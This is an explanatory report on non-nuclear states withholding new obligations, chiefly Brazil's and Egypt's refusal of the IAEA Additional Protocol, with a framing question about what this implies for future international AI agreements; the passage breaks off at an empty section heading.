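# Withholding new obligations until promises are kept: non-nuclear states and disarmament, and the prospect for AI agreements

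## What were non-nuclear states promised, and what more are they asked to accept?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal, announced in 2003, is still legally disputed. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

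The treaty defines the nuclear-weapon states as the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons. Since the late 1990s, Brazil, Egypt and some other non-nuclear states have declined to accept stricter inspections than those they agreed to when they joined, partly, they say, because the nuclear powers have not kept their own promises under the treaty.

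### The exchange in the treaty

The four articles that matter most here are in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes in full. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

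Article III requires the same states to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The agreement must cover all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The founding parties had 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to begin negotiating, and a state that joins later must begin by the day it joins. The agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks.

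Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must also co-operate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for "the needs of the developing areas of the world".

Under Article VI, the disarmament clause, each party promises to negotiate "in good faith" on "effective measures" for ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and for nuclear disarmament. Each must also negotiate on a broader treaty that would bring about general and complete disarmament, with international control. The duty falls on every party, although only five have recognised nuclear arsenals.

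Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Its phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, and the article does not say who would verify disarmament or what would count as an effective measure. Safeguards agreements do have a deadline, so anyone can check whether a non-nuclear state is late with its agreement, but not whether a nuclear state is late in disarming.

This unevenness goes back to the drafting. Scheinman (2021), a former US nonproliferation envoy, recounts in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* that the first American and Soviet drafts contained no disarmament obligation. Non-nuclear states insisted on one to balance their own pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. Scheinman describes two legal readings that have competed ever since. Most non-nuclear parties hold that the two obligations have equal standing, so the five nuclear-weapon states must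 achieve disarmament as well as discuss it. A non-binding advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice in 1996 supports them. On the other reading, disarmament is an aspiration secondary to the treaty's main purpose, and Article VI is deliberately vague.

The wording favours the second reading on timing. But the nuclear powers still promised to negotiate in good faith, and a state can break that promise by not negotiating. The five cite deep cuts in their arsenals since the Cold War as evidence of good faith. That case has become harder to make since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

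### What the original inspections could see

The agreement that Article III requires is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), and it relies mainly on bookkeeping. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, with a separate balance for each small area, and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then make their own measurements. If a fuel plant starts the year with 10 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 48, it should hold 12. The agency reports any difference between the books and the measured stock as "material unaccounted for", together with the margin of error. The aim is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity in time to act on it, and to deter diversion through the risk of detection.

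The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between inspectors' visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras.

The template also limits what the agency may ask for. It may require only the minimum information it needs, and the inspection procedures do not reach uranium mining or ore processing. The larger limit is that in practice the agency can inspect only the facilities and activities the government has declared, even though the agreement legally covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). Specialists distinguish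 correctness (whether what the state declared is true) from completeness (whether it declared everything). For two decades inspectors worked on correctness. According to *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011), an article from VERTIC, a research centre on treaty verification, the assumption was that a secret programme would have to draw on declared material or plants, and so would show up in the state's nuclear accounts.

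Iraq proved the assumption wrong. It was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its declared facilities every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams found an extensive covert weapons programme that those visits had almost entirely missed. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones under inspection, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed. The declared accounts could balance perfectly without revealing a separate, undeclared programme. In 1992 the agency also found that North Korea had concealed plutonium from a declared reactor.

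The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform effort called Programme 93+2. It could introduce some measures under its existing authority, such as environmental sampling at declared sites and the use of satellite images, but it concluded that it needed new legal authority for others, above all for information about and access to the whole of a state's nuclear industry. A committee open to all member states began drafting in July 1996, with 61 of them present. In May 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, which Brazil and Egypt have refused.

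### What the Additional Protocol adds

A state can adopt an additional protocol only as a supplement to its existing safeguards agreement. Thirteen European Union states without nuclear weapons signed one together in 1998. Their text, available as the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), follows the model closely enough to show how the system works.

It starts with a much larger declaration, due within 180 days. Much of this declaration covers things that contain no nuclear material, which is the focus of a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state describes its research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from uranium ore to waste) even where no uranium or plutonium is involved. It describes every building on each nuclear site, with a map, and the scale of any manufacturing of sensitive components. It reports the location and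 capacity of its uranium mines, and its general plans for the next ten years. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to find out about and report enrichment or reprocessing research that the government neither funds nor controls. The state updates the declaration by 15 May each year. The declaration shows what a country would be capable of building, as well as what material it holds.

The state reports exports on a tighter timetable. Every quarter, it gives the quantity, destination and date of each shipment abroad of listed nuclear equipment and non-nuclear material. An importing state must, when asked, confirm what a supplier has reported. The agency can then compare one country's reported exports with another country's declaration.

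Inspectors may also visit in person, which the protocol calls complementary access. They choose places selectively on nuclear sites and at mines to check that nothing is undeclared, and visit other declared locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They may not check the whole declaration "mechanistically or systematically". They must give written notice with reasons, normally at least 24 hours ahead. For a building on a site they are already visiting, the minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may send its own people with the inspectors, and it normally gets a chance to explain an inconsistency before the agency asks for access, unless delay would defeat the purpose.

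Environmental sampling gives the agency its broadest access. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or vegetation, and laboratories look for traces of undeclared material or activity. The agency may ask to do this at any location it specifies, declared or not. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at neighbouring locations or by other means. The agency may not seek access for sampling across a wide area until the Board has approved the method.

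These powers are considerable, but the drafters limited them in a way that bears on later complaints about industrial secrets. A state can ask for "managed access", which lets it shield commercially sensitive information, or information that would help others build weapons, for instance by shrouding a machine. It cannot use managed access to stop inspectors from establishing that a place contains no undeclared nuclear activity.

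An additional protocol lets the IAEA draw a stronger conclusion about a state's nuclear material. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can conclude each year that declared material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an additional protocol in force, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Of the 137 states that had both in force in 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 and could vouch only for declared material for 61. Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time that year, thirteen years after its protocol took effect.

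### Voluntary to accept, binding once accepted

No state has to conclude an additional protocol, but once one is in force, it binds the state like any other treaty, according to the IAEA fact sheet *The Additional Protocol*. The NPT parties agreed at their 2010 conference that concluding one is "the sovereign decision of any state". By April 2026, 144 states had one in force.

According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, a non-nuclear state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that wants a protocol must accept every provision of the model, while the nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) records that the American protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, and that those of Russia and China give inspectors no physical access to any facility. The rules differ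 because the nuclear-weapon states are already known to have weapons programmes, so inspectors don't need to find out whether they do. But this means that the states pressing hardest for universal acceptance carry much less of the burden themselves.

Some specialists dispute that the protocol is optional. The VERTIC article points out that Article III commits states to "the Agency's safeguards system", and argues that this system has always evolved and now includes the protocol. On that view, the protocol only spells out what parties already owe, because the agency always had the right and the duty to check that declarations were complete. The argument is somewhat persuasive as an account of the treaty's purpose, but the history of the 1990s weakens it as a legal claim. The same article concedes that two successive heads of the IAEA accepted the description "voluntary" while the text was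 under negotiation. The agency would also probably not have asked its members for new authority if the old agreements had already given inspectors all these rights in a usable form. A state without the protocol is therefore not in breach of the NPT for that reason, although the agency is less able to vouch for it.

### Refusing more while keeping the rest

The parties argue about this mainly at review conferences, normally held every five years, where they assess the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. A single objection can block the document, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without one. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states, negotiates as a bloc at these conferences. Nuclear exporters set common conditions for trade through a separate forum, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which could in principle require customers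 to accept measures that the treaty leaves optional.

Withholding means refusing new obligations while keeping those already accepted. It is often a form of linkage, in which a state makes its acceptance of one obligation depend on another party's performance of a different one. Scheinman describes the grievance behind it, which is that non-nuclear states should not have to take on more nonproliferation duties until they see a deeper commitment to disarmament. But a state can cite Article VI while withholding for other reasons, such as wanting to protect a technology or objecting that a neighbour has accepted less.

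The tactic relies on withholding new obligations because existing ones give non-nuclear states little to bargain with. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state remains in the NPT. The treaty originally required its parties to decide after twenty-five years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up the chance to make a later renewal conditional on disarmament.

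Withholding new obligations differs from breaking the treaty, which involves duties a state has already accepted. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2025, and by October 2026 the agency had reported the country to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Withholding also differs from leaving the treaty, which Article X allows on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised a country's supreme interests. North Korea invoked that right. A state that withholds stays in the treaty, and inspectors continue to visit its declared plants. Iran's handling of its additional protocol is close to the border between withholding and retreat, since it signed the protocol in 2003, applied it provisionally, and then stopped without ever bringing it into force.

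An international agreement on AI might ask states without leading AI companies to accept restrictions and compute verification (checks on how computing power is being used) in return for a promised share of the benefits. Would governments of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) withhold their acceptance until the benefits arrived? If so, how could negotiators design an agreement in which neither side has to act first and trust the other to follow?

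## Why does Brazil refuse the Additional Protocol?

Brazil mines uranium, enriches it and makes it into reactor fuel, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It has put all its declared nuclear material under inspection but has never accepted an additional protocol. Its officials have given several arguments for refusing, only one of which depends on what the nuclear powers do with their arsenals.

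Brazil stayed out of the NPT for thirty years. The Brazilian ambassador Duarte (2017), in *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts*, traces its objections to the 1960s, when Brazil complained that the draft treaty divided countries into two permanent classes and restricted the technology that developing countries could pursue. By the 1990s nearly every other country had joined, and doubts about Brazil's intentions were making it harder to buy materials that its industry needed, so Brazil acceded in 1998. Its Congress approved accession on the understanding, recorded in the decree, that effective measures would be taken to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons. Brazil therefore linked its obligations to disarmament before its public quarrel with the IAEA over inspections, which makes the link hard to dismiss as an excuse invented for that quarrel.

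### The dispute at Resende

The dispute began at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, where Brazil was preparing to enrich uranium with centrifuges. These spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that both reactors and bombs use. In early 2004, IAEA inspectors found parts of the plant and its equipment hidden from view, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Brazilian officials confirmed this and said inspectors could test the surrounding area and the uranium entering and leaving the plant, but could not look at the centrifuges. They said the centrifuges were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier designs, and that competitors could copy what the inspectors saw.

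This was a reasonable offer for accounting purposes, because inspectors who can measure everything that goes in and comes out can tell whether uranium is missing without seeing the rotors. But they also need to see how the equipment fits together to know whether an operator could enrich uranium beyond the declared level or divert some of it through extra pipes. The IAEA did not suspect Brazil of building a bomb, but its officials worried about the precedent because governments were pressing Iran and North Korea to accept similar inspections at the time.

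Two other events had increased tensions. In 2003, Roberto Amaral, then Brazil's science minister, said that the country needed research capabilities in every field, including the knowledge required to make nuclear weapons. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva quickly distanced himself from the remark. In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed to stop countries without enrichment technology from acquiring it. A Brazilian diplomat told the *Washington Post* that Brazil disliked treaties that were "discriminatory in their intent".

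In May 2004 Roberto Abdenur, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, tried to ease concerns. He said Brazil had never ruled out signing an additional protocol and was reviewing the text carefully, but he did not want the protocol to become universal. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* quotes him as calling it "good, but not a one-size-fits-all agreement". He also wanted other governments to acknowledge that Brazil was in a "special situation" because it had once had a nuclear weapons programme and had ended it. On Resende, he said the dispute was about how safeguards applied, not whether they did. In his reported remarks, he did not make signing conditional on disarmament.

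The plant started commercial operation in 2006, under inspection. Brazil did not sign.

### The condition of 2008

Brazil's explicit condition dates from the government's National Defence Strategy of December 2008 (*Estratégia Nacional de Defesa*, 2008). The government wrote that Brazil would not accept additions to the NPT designed to extend the treaty's restrictions "sem que as potências nucleares tenham avançado" (unless the nuclear powers have advanced) on the treaty's central premise, "seu próprio desarmamento nuclear" (their own nuclear disarmament).

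"Advanced" requires much less than "disarmed", but the government did not define the term. It said Brazil would refuse new restrictions without progress, but it did not promise to do anything in return if progress came.

The sentence closes a passage about technological independence. Shortly before it, the government calls for full national control of the submarine's fuel cycle, including industrial-scale enrichment, and pledges to keep open Brazil's routes to developing nuclear technology. The government argued that Brazil had renounced nuclear weapons and should not also deprive itself of nuclear technology. On this view, Brazil has already made one large concession in the expectation of disarmament, and a second would harm its industry.

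Brazilian diplomats have kept to this position, though their emphasis has changed. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's review conference, Brazil repeated the condition and presented it as a consequence of its "impeccable track record" with inspectors. It also asked the parties to judge any new nonproliferation commitment, including stronger verification, in light of how fully the whole treaty had been implemented. In August 2023 Brazil called proposals that would worsen the imbalance between disarmament and nonproliferation "the wrong medicine for the ailments of the regime", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2024).

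At the 2026 review conference, Brazil (2026) renewed this grievance on 1 May, when it complained of a "deficit of implementation" and cited the recent expiry of New START. Four days later, in the committee that deals with inspections, Brazil (2026) argued that nonproliferation "cannot be meaningfully pursued in isolation" from disarmament. In the same speech, it also discussed the protocol's voluntary status, the existing inspections, the constitution and the submarine.

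By then the 2008 text was no longer in force. The Ministry of Defence's *Política Nacional de Defesa, Estratégia Nacional de Defesa* (2025) opens with a decree, signed by Lula in November 2025, that approved a new defence policy and strategy and repealed the 2008 decree. The ministry revises these texts every four years, so the repeal is weak evidence of a change in nuclear policy, and the speeches of May 2026 suggest that the policy continues. The one small difference is that on 5 May Brazil defended its right to stay outside the protocol without repeating its flat pledge to refuse. That leaves a future government slightly more room to sign, though Brazil gave no hint that it was considering doing so.

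### What ABACC can and cannot verify

Brazil's strongest practical argument is that two sets of inspectors already check its nuclear material. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors examine the other's plants. Later that year the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which is the comprehensive safeguards agreement for both countries.

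In 2015 Brazil reported having 25 nuclear facilities, all under the safeguards of both agencies, with about 60 on-site inspections a year. The facilities included an enrichment laboratory and a pilot enrichment plant on military sites. In a working paper on its submarine programme, Brazil (2022) described its navy's nuclear plants as the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards. Few countries let a neighbour's experts inspect such sites, and those experts have their own reasons to look carefully.

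For the most part, though, ABACC repeats the IAEA's work. It runs a common system of accounts for nuclear material and checks the accounts against what is there. Brazil's own claims are limited to declared material. In 2015 it reported that both agencies had found all such material in peaceful use, and in 2026 it again cited the absence of any diversion. Brazil's arrangements don't establish that there are no undeclared materials or activities. ABACC's *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026) describes the Additional Protocol as a way for the IAEA to reach that conclusion.

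The Additional Protocol mainly changes where inspectors can go. It lets the IAEA ask, usually at a day's notice, to see places that hold no nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. ABACC's inspectors track nuclear material, so their accounts don't cover a workshop or research laboratory with no uranium in it. Short-notice access, which people often describe as the missing element, is only part of the difference, because the standard safeguards agreement already lets the IAEA make some routine inspections of declared plants without warning.

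A defender of ABACC could reply that thirty-five years of daily contact between the two countries' nuclear establishments would make a secret programme hard to hide. This is plausible, but knowledge gained through such contact is informal, and neither agency can turn it into a finding that other governments can rely on. The ABACC argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that Brazil is uninspected, but a much weaker reply to the case for the protocol.

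### Argentina's position

Argentina has the same safeguards agreement as Brazil and has also rejected the additional protocol, but its interests differ. In a dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008, Costa concludes that in the 2000s Brazil put technological autonomy and international status first, while Argentina wanted wider access to foreign markets.

Argentina hopes to sell nuclear technology abroad, so it has more reason than Brazil to want the IAEA's broader conclusion, and it has no nuclear submarine programme of comparable standing to protect. This suggests that Argentina is uneasy with Brazil's refusal, though official statements provide less evidence of it. Signing alone would isolate Brazil and undercut the two countries' joint claim that ABACC is enough, but while Argentina waits it goes without the broader conclusion, partly for the sake of Brazil's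 submarine programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group eased the problem in 2011 by accepting membership of ABACC as an alternative to the protocol for the time being, so solidarity with Brazil has harmed Argentina less than it might have.

Argentina does not appear to have moved toward an Additional Protocol in 2025 or 2026. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' conduct against the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, still recommended in mid-2026 that Argentina conclude one. Argentina and Brazil's shared institutions continue to operate as before. ABACC (2026) reports that the committee overseeing the Quadripartite Agreement held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026, with both foreign ministries and the IAEA present.

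### Industrial secrets

The Resende dispute weakens Brazil's argument about trade secrets in one respect. It arose under Brazil's existing safeguards agreement, so staying outside the protocol did not prevent a dispute over what inspectors could see. The protocol at least has a procedure for handling such disputes, called managed access.

But the argument still has some force. The protocol requires a wider declaration, which would cover Brazil's centrifuge workshops and enrichment research. Managed access protects what an inspector might see on a visit, but it does little to hide the overall shape and scale of an industry that the state has to declare.

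Money alone is unlikely to explain the secrecy. At the time of the dispute, Brazil expected the Resende plant to save it $10 million to $12 million a year on reactor fuel, and exports were a more distant hope. Brazil has far more at stake in its nuclear-powered submarine. According to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*, the navy's programme has cost close to 40 billion reais since 2008 and needed an extra billion in 2026 to avoid disruption. The commercial and naval interests also overlap, since Brazil developed its centrifuges at Aramar, the navy's research centre, and will use the same technology to make fuel for the submarine's reactor.

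### Uranium in a submarine

The NPT does not forbid non-nuclear states from running submarines on nuclear power. Brazil's submarine will carry only conventional weapons, and Brazil justifies it by pointing to the 4.5 million square kilometres of sea where it claims economic rights and gets close to 85 per cent of its oil. Monitoring the submarine's fuel is difficult because inspectors cannot visit a submarine on patrol to count the fuel, and a navy does not want outsiders to work out a reactor's performance from the fuel's design.

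Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement sets out "special procedures" for using safeguarded uranium for propulsion. The government must first tell the IAEA, and make clear that the use breaks no earlier undertaking to the agency and that the uranium will not go into weapons or other explosive devices while the special procedures apply. The two sides then agree on an arrangement to replace ordinary inspection for as long as the uranium is used for propulsion. Brazil expects ABACC to keep a record of the total quantity and composition of the material. Spent fuel would go from the submarine to a cooling pool and then to dry storage, where normal safeguards would resume.

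The article does not say what the special procedures are, and no country has yet completed a set that could serve as a model. InDepthNews' *Nuclear Submarines and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* describes the arrangement as exempting submarine fuel from safeguards. Brazil rejects that description and says the IAEA will still be able to confirm that no material has been diverted. Which of them is right depends on the text of the procedures, which has not been written yet.

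Brazil began discussing the subject with the IAEA in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022. That autumn the IAEA responded with its own concept for protecting sensitive information, according to its *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). In the eighteen months to November 2024 the parties met four more times, mostly about the land-based prototype of the reactor. Brazil sent updated design information for the prototype, and inspectors visited the building to verify it, using a procedure the three sides had worked out to protect secrets. A year later Japan's delegate noted that the talks had accelerated (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). In May 2026 Brazil was still describing regular consultations, and the arrangement was not finished. Once it is, the Director General will send it to the IAEA's Board.

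Brazil maintains that its right to use Article 13 does not depend on having an additional protocol. This is a sound reading of the agreement, but the two issues are hard to separate in verification. The submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb without further enrichment, but producing it takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. While some of this uranium is out of inspectors' ordinary view, the IAEA would particularly want to rule out a hidden plant that could enrich it further, and the protocol is its main tool for doing so. The submarine therefore makes the protocol more valuable to the IAEA, but it also makes the navy less inclined to accept it.

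In 2024, after press reports that France would keep helping Brazil with the submarine, the IAEA wrote to Paris and cited France's reporting duties under its own additional protocol. France replied that its help, which began in 2008, concerned the conventional parts of the boat, and that it would continue to declare anything relevant. The IAEA could not have asked Brazil on the same basis, because Brazil has no additional protocol.

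### A right to refuse and a claim to trust

Brazil also insists, correctly, that the protocol is voluntary. A 2023 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, which Hiroshima for Global Peace quotes, describes the protocol as part of an "enhanced verification standard" only for states that have brought it into force. But the protocol's voluntary status doesn't explain why Brazil refuses it. Brazil uses this argument mainly to stop other governments from making the protocol a condition of nuclear trade or of other treaty rights.

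Brazil's claim to trust rests on its 1988 constitution, which permits nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of Congress. This is a serious commitment, and most states have nothing like it. But "peaceful" has a broad meaning here, because Brazil and Argentina count naval propulsion as a peaceful use under their 1991 agreement.

Brazil's history also gives outsiders some reason for caution. Under military rule the armed forces ran what Duarte calls a "parallel" programme, which mastered enrichment before President José Sarney disclosed its results in 1987. In 1990 President Fernando Collor announced that Brazil would not pursue research into nuclear explosives. Brazil had not yet joined the NPT, so it had no duty under the treaty to declare the programme, and Duarte denies that it was ever in an arms race with Argentina. The government's 2015 report stated that Brazil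 had never developed nuclear weapons, while Abdenur referred in 2004 to a weapons programme that Brazil had ended. Both statements can be true, but there is some tension between them. This history suggests why Brazil's good record since 1991 doesn't reassure everyone, since accounting for declared material would not have revealed a programme like that of the 1980s.

### If disarmament advanced

Brazil's condition has been partly tested once, in April 2010, about sixteen months after Brazil published it. That month the United States and Russia signed New START, and the United States narrowed the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. Brazil welcomed the new American commitment to disarmament, but the two governments still disagreed about how to deal with proliferation (Dalaqua 2013, *Brazil and the Prague Agenda*), and Brazil did not sign the protocol. Brazil could fairly point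 out that the Obama administration sent the treaty to the Senate with a ten-year plan to maintain American warheads and modernise the infrastructure behind them. The episode shows that Brazil decides for itself what counts as having "advanced", and that one bilateral treaty was not enough.

If the nuclear powers went much further and made deep, verified cuts, Brazil would lose the complaint it makes most prominently at review conferences, and a president who wanted to sign would find it easier to defend the decision in Congress. Brazil's other arguments would remain. ABACC would still be inspecting, the centrifuges would still be proprietary, the protocol would still be optional, and the navy would still want to keep its reactor fuel out of sight. The navy's concern about its submarine fuel is the obstacle most likely to ease without help from the United States or Russia. Once Brazil and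 the IAEA have agreed in writing on what inspectors may see of the fuel and the prototype, the navy will know which secrets are safe and have less to fear from the protocol.

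## Why does Egypt refuse, and what has Israel to do with it?

Egypt shares Brazil's complaint that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Both countries belong to the New Agenda Coalition, with Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. On 30 April 2026 the coalition told the review conference that the nuclear-weapon states had failed to advance disarmament in line with Article VI (New Agenda Coalition, 2026). But Egypt also complains that its neighbour Israel remains outside the NPT with a nuclear arsenal that it neither confirms nor denies, and that complaint would remain even if the five recognised nuclear powers disarmed.

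The NPT's text gives Egypt much less support on Israel than on disarmament. Article VI requires the nuclear powers that joined the treaty to pursue disarmament negotiations, but no article requires the parties to bring in a state that stayed out. Israel never joined, so it has broken no promise under the treaty. Egypt's claim that other governments have obligations to it over Israel rests on later bargains, above all a 1995 resolution.

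### Ratifying before Israel

Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 and said it would ratify if Israel joined, but it ratified anyway in 1981. Nabil Fahmy, a senior Egyptian diplomat who later became foreign minister, explained why in Elbahtimy (2017), *Oral History Interview with Nabil Fahmy*. He said the understanding in 1981 was that the Americans would get Israel on board. He mentioned no written undertaking, and he remembered American officials saying later that they had promised only their best effort.

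Egypt has since been much slower to commit itself. In 1992 it led the Arab League in refusing to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stayed out of the NPT (The Washington Institute, *President Mubarak's Visit and the Middle East Nuclear Debate*, 1995). It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and in 2005 Foreign Minister Ahmed Aboul Gheit said Egypt would not ratify it until Israel joined the NPT (JURIST, *Egypt refuses to ratify nuclear treaty*, 2005). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt* lists two more treaties that Egypt has signed but not ratified, one banning biological weapons and the other making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

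Mamdouh writes in *Egypt and the WMDFZ in the Middle East* that Cairo describes these pending ratifications as leverage over Israel. The condition is unusual because it links two kinds of weapon. Egypt will not give up a chemical option while Israel keeps a nuclear one. The condition also predates the Additional Protocol by five years, so Egypt already had a policy that covered the protocol when the IAEA offered it in 1997. Not every refusal is about Israel, though. Fahmy recalled that Egypt stayed out of the landmines convention because the military objected, citing the country's terrain.

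### The bargain of 1995

The 1995 conference had to decide how long to extend the NPT. For three years before it, Egypt had tried to put nuclear weapons on the agenda of a regional arms control group in the Arab-Israeli peace process, but Israel would discuss little beyond conventional security. Early in 1995 Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, reportedly offered a statement that Israel intended to discuss a zone free of weapons of mass destruction about two years after a comprehensive peace that included Iraq and Iran. Egypt wanted the discussions to start at once. Fahmy remembered reaching an agreement with Peres's team that fell apart within a week.

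Egypt was also losing allies. South Africa supported indefinite extension, which split the Non-Aligned Movement, and in March the Arab League's foreign ministers let each member decide for itself. At the conference, 111 of the 175 participating states, enough to win a vote, sponsored a Canadian proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. Egypt planned to vote against extension and to propose a resolution that named Israel as the only state in the region outside the treaty.

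Then the United States decided it wanted the extension to pass without a vote, to show unity. Egypt could not defeat the extension, but it could demand a vote, and Fahmy believed several other states would then have declined to vote yes. "The minute they decided to try to get consensus they gave us leverage," he told Elbahtimy.

In the last week Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, proposed passing the extension without a vote but holding a vote on Egypt's resolution. The Egyptians insisted on the same procedure for both. Albright said she could not support a text that named Israel. Fahmy replied that the United States could then submit its own text with Russia and the United Kingdom, the treaty's other two depositaries (the governments that hold its official documents). The three governments did so, dropping Israel's name and proposing a zone free of all weapons of mass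 destruction, not only nuclear ones.

Fahmy was describing his own negotiating success twenty-two years later, so his version of who said what deserves some caution. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) supports the outline of his account. The three depositaries submitted the resolution on 10 May, one day before the decision, and the conference waived its 24-hour rule to act on it. The conference adopted the extension and the resolution without a vote. Egypt's delegate, Nabil Elaraby, then said that his country could not support indefinite extension before every state had joined the treaty.

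In the same speech, Elaraby called for a stronger IAEA inspection regime. He may have been thinking mainly of Israel's reactors, but the remark suggests that two years before the protocol appeared, Egypt did not object to tougher inspections as such.

### What the sponsors promised

The resolution called on every Middle Eastern state outside the NPT to join and to accept full inspections, and it asked for practical steps towards the zone. Three nuclear powers sponsored it, and it made Egypt's demand a commitment by the treaty's parties. In 2010 the parties agreed that the resolution was part of the basis on which they had extended the treaty without a vote.

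Ahram Online's *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons* (2025) reports that Cairo calls the resolution a binding commitment. Fahmy was more careful, saying "We didn't get any legal promises," though he thought the sponsors' names should have guaranteed "some integrity". His description seems fairer, because the sponsors took on a political duty to try and could be at fault for not trying, but only Israel could decide to join.

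The text also left room for dispute over whether peace or disarmament should come first. Its opening paragraph endorses the Middle East peace process and presents it as contributing to the zone. Misher, in *Egyptian Nuclear Leadership* (2009), reads this as tying Israel's accession to progress towards peace, which is close to Israel's own position. Egypt replies that arms control cannot wait for peace. It objects to Israel making disarmament conditional on peace, even though it makes its own signatures conditional on Israel's.

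### Two decades without a zone

The sponsors did little in the first five years. In 2000, after Egypt threatened to block that year's review conference, the parties named Israel in their final document for the first time. In 2010 they agreed to a conference in 2012 that every state in the region would attend. The organisers took almost seventeen months to appoint a facilitator, the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava, who held more than 300 consultations. The organisers then postponed the conference without setting a new date.

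In a later account for the UN, Egypt called the postponement a breach of the organisers' obligations and said that all but one country in the region had committed to attend. According to openDemocracy, Thomas Countryman, a senior American official, called the postponement a "major disappointment" but denied that it was a breach.

On 29 April 2013 Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting for the next review conference. Its ambassador, Hisham Badr, said that other states could not keep agreeing to outcomes that nobody carried out and still expect Egypt to abide by "the concessions we gave for this outcome" (Fihn, 2013, *Discussions about consultations for convening a conference*). The delegation left before the chair had finished replying. *The Walkout* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2013) called the walkout unprecedented in the treaty's history. The other Arab states had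 voiced the same frustration but did not join Egypt in leaving.

Badr's sentence is linkage in its plainest form, and it also shows the weakness of Egypt's position. Egypt's main concession was letting the indefinite extension pass without a vote, and it could not take that back without leaving the treaty. It could only walk out of the meeting, and it continued to accept the inspections it had agreed to in 1982.

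Since 2019 the UN has convened a separate series of conferences on the zone. Israel and the United States attended none of the five sessions held by November 2024. At the sixth, Egypt asked that the 2026 review conference reaffirm the 1995 commitments and adopt specific measures to carry them out (UNIDIR's *Statement by Egypt at the Sixth Session of the Conference*). The review conference ended without a final document.

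### How Egypt explains its refusal of the protocol

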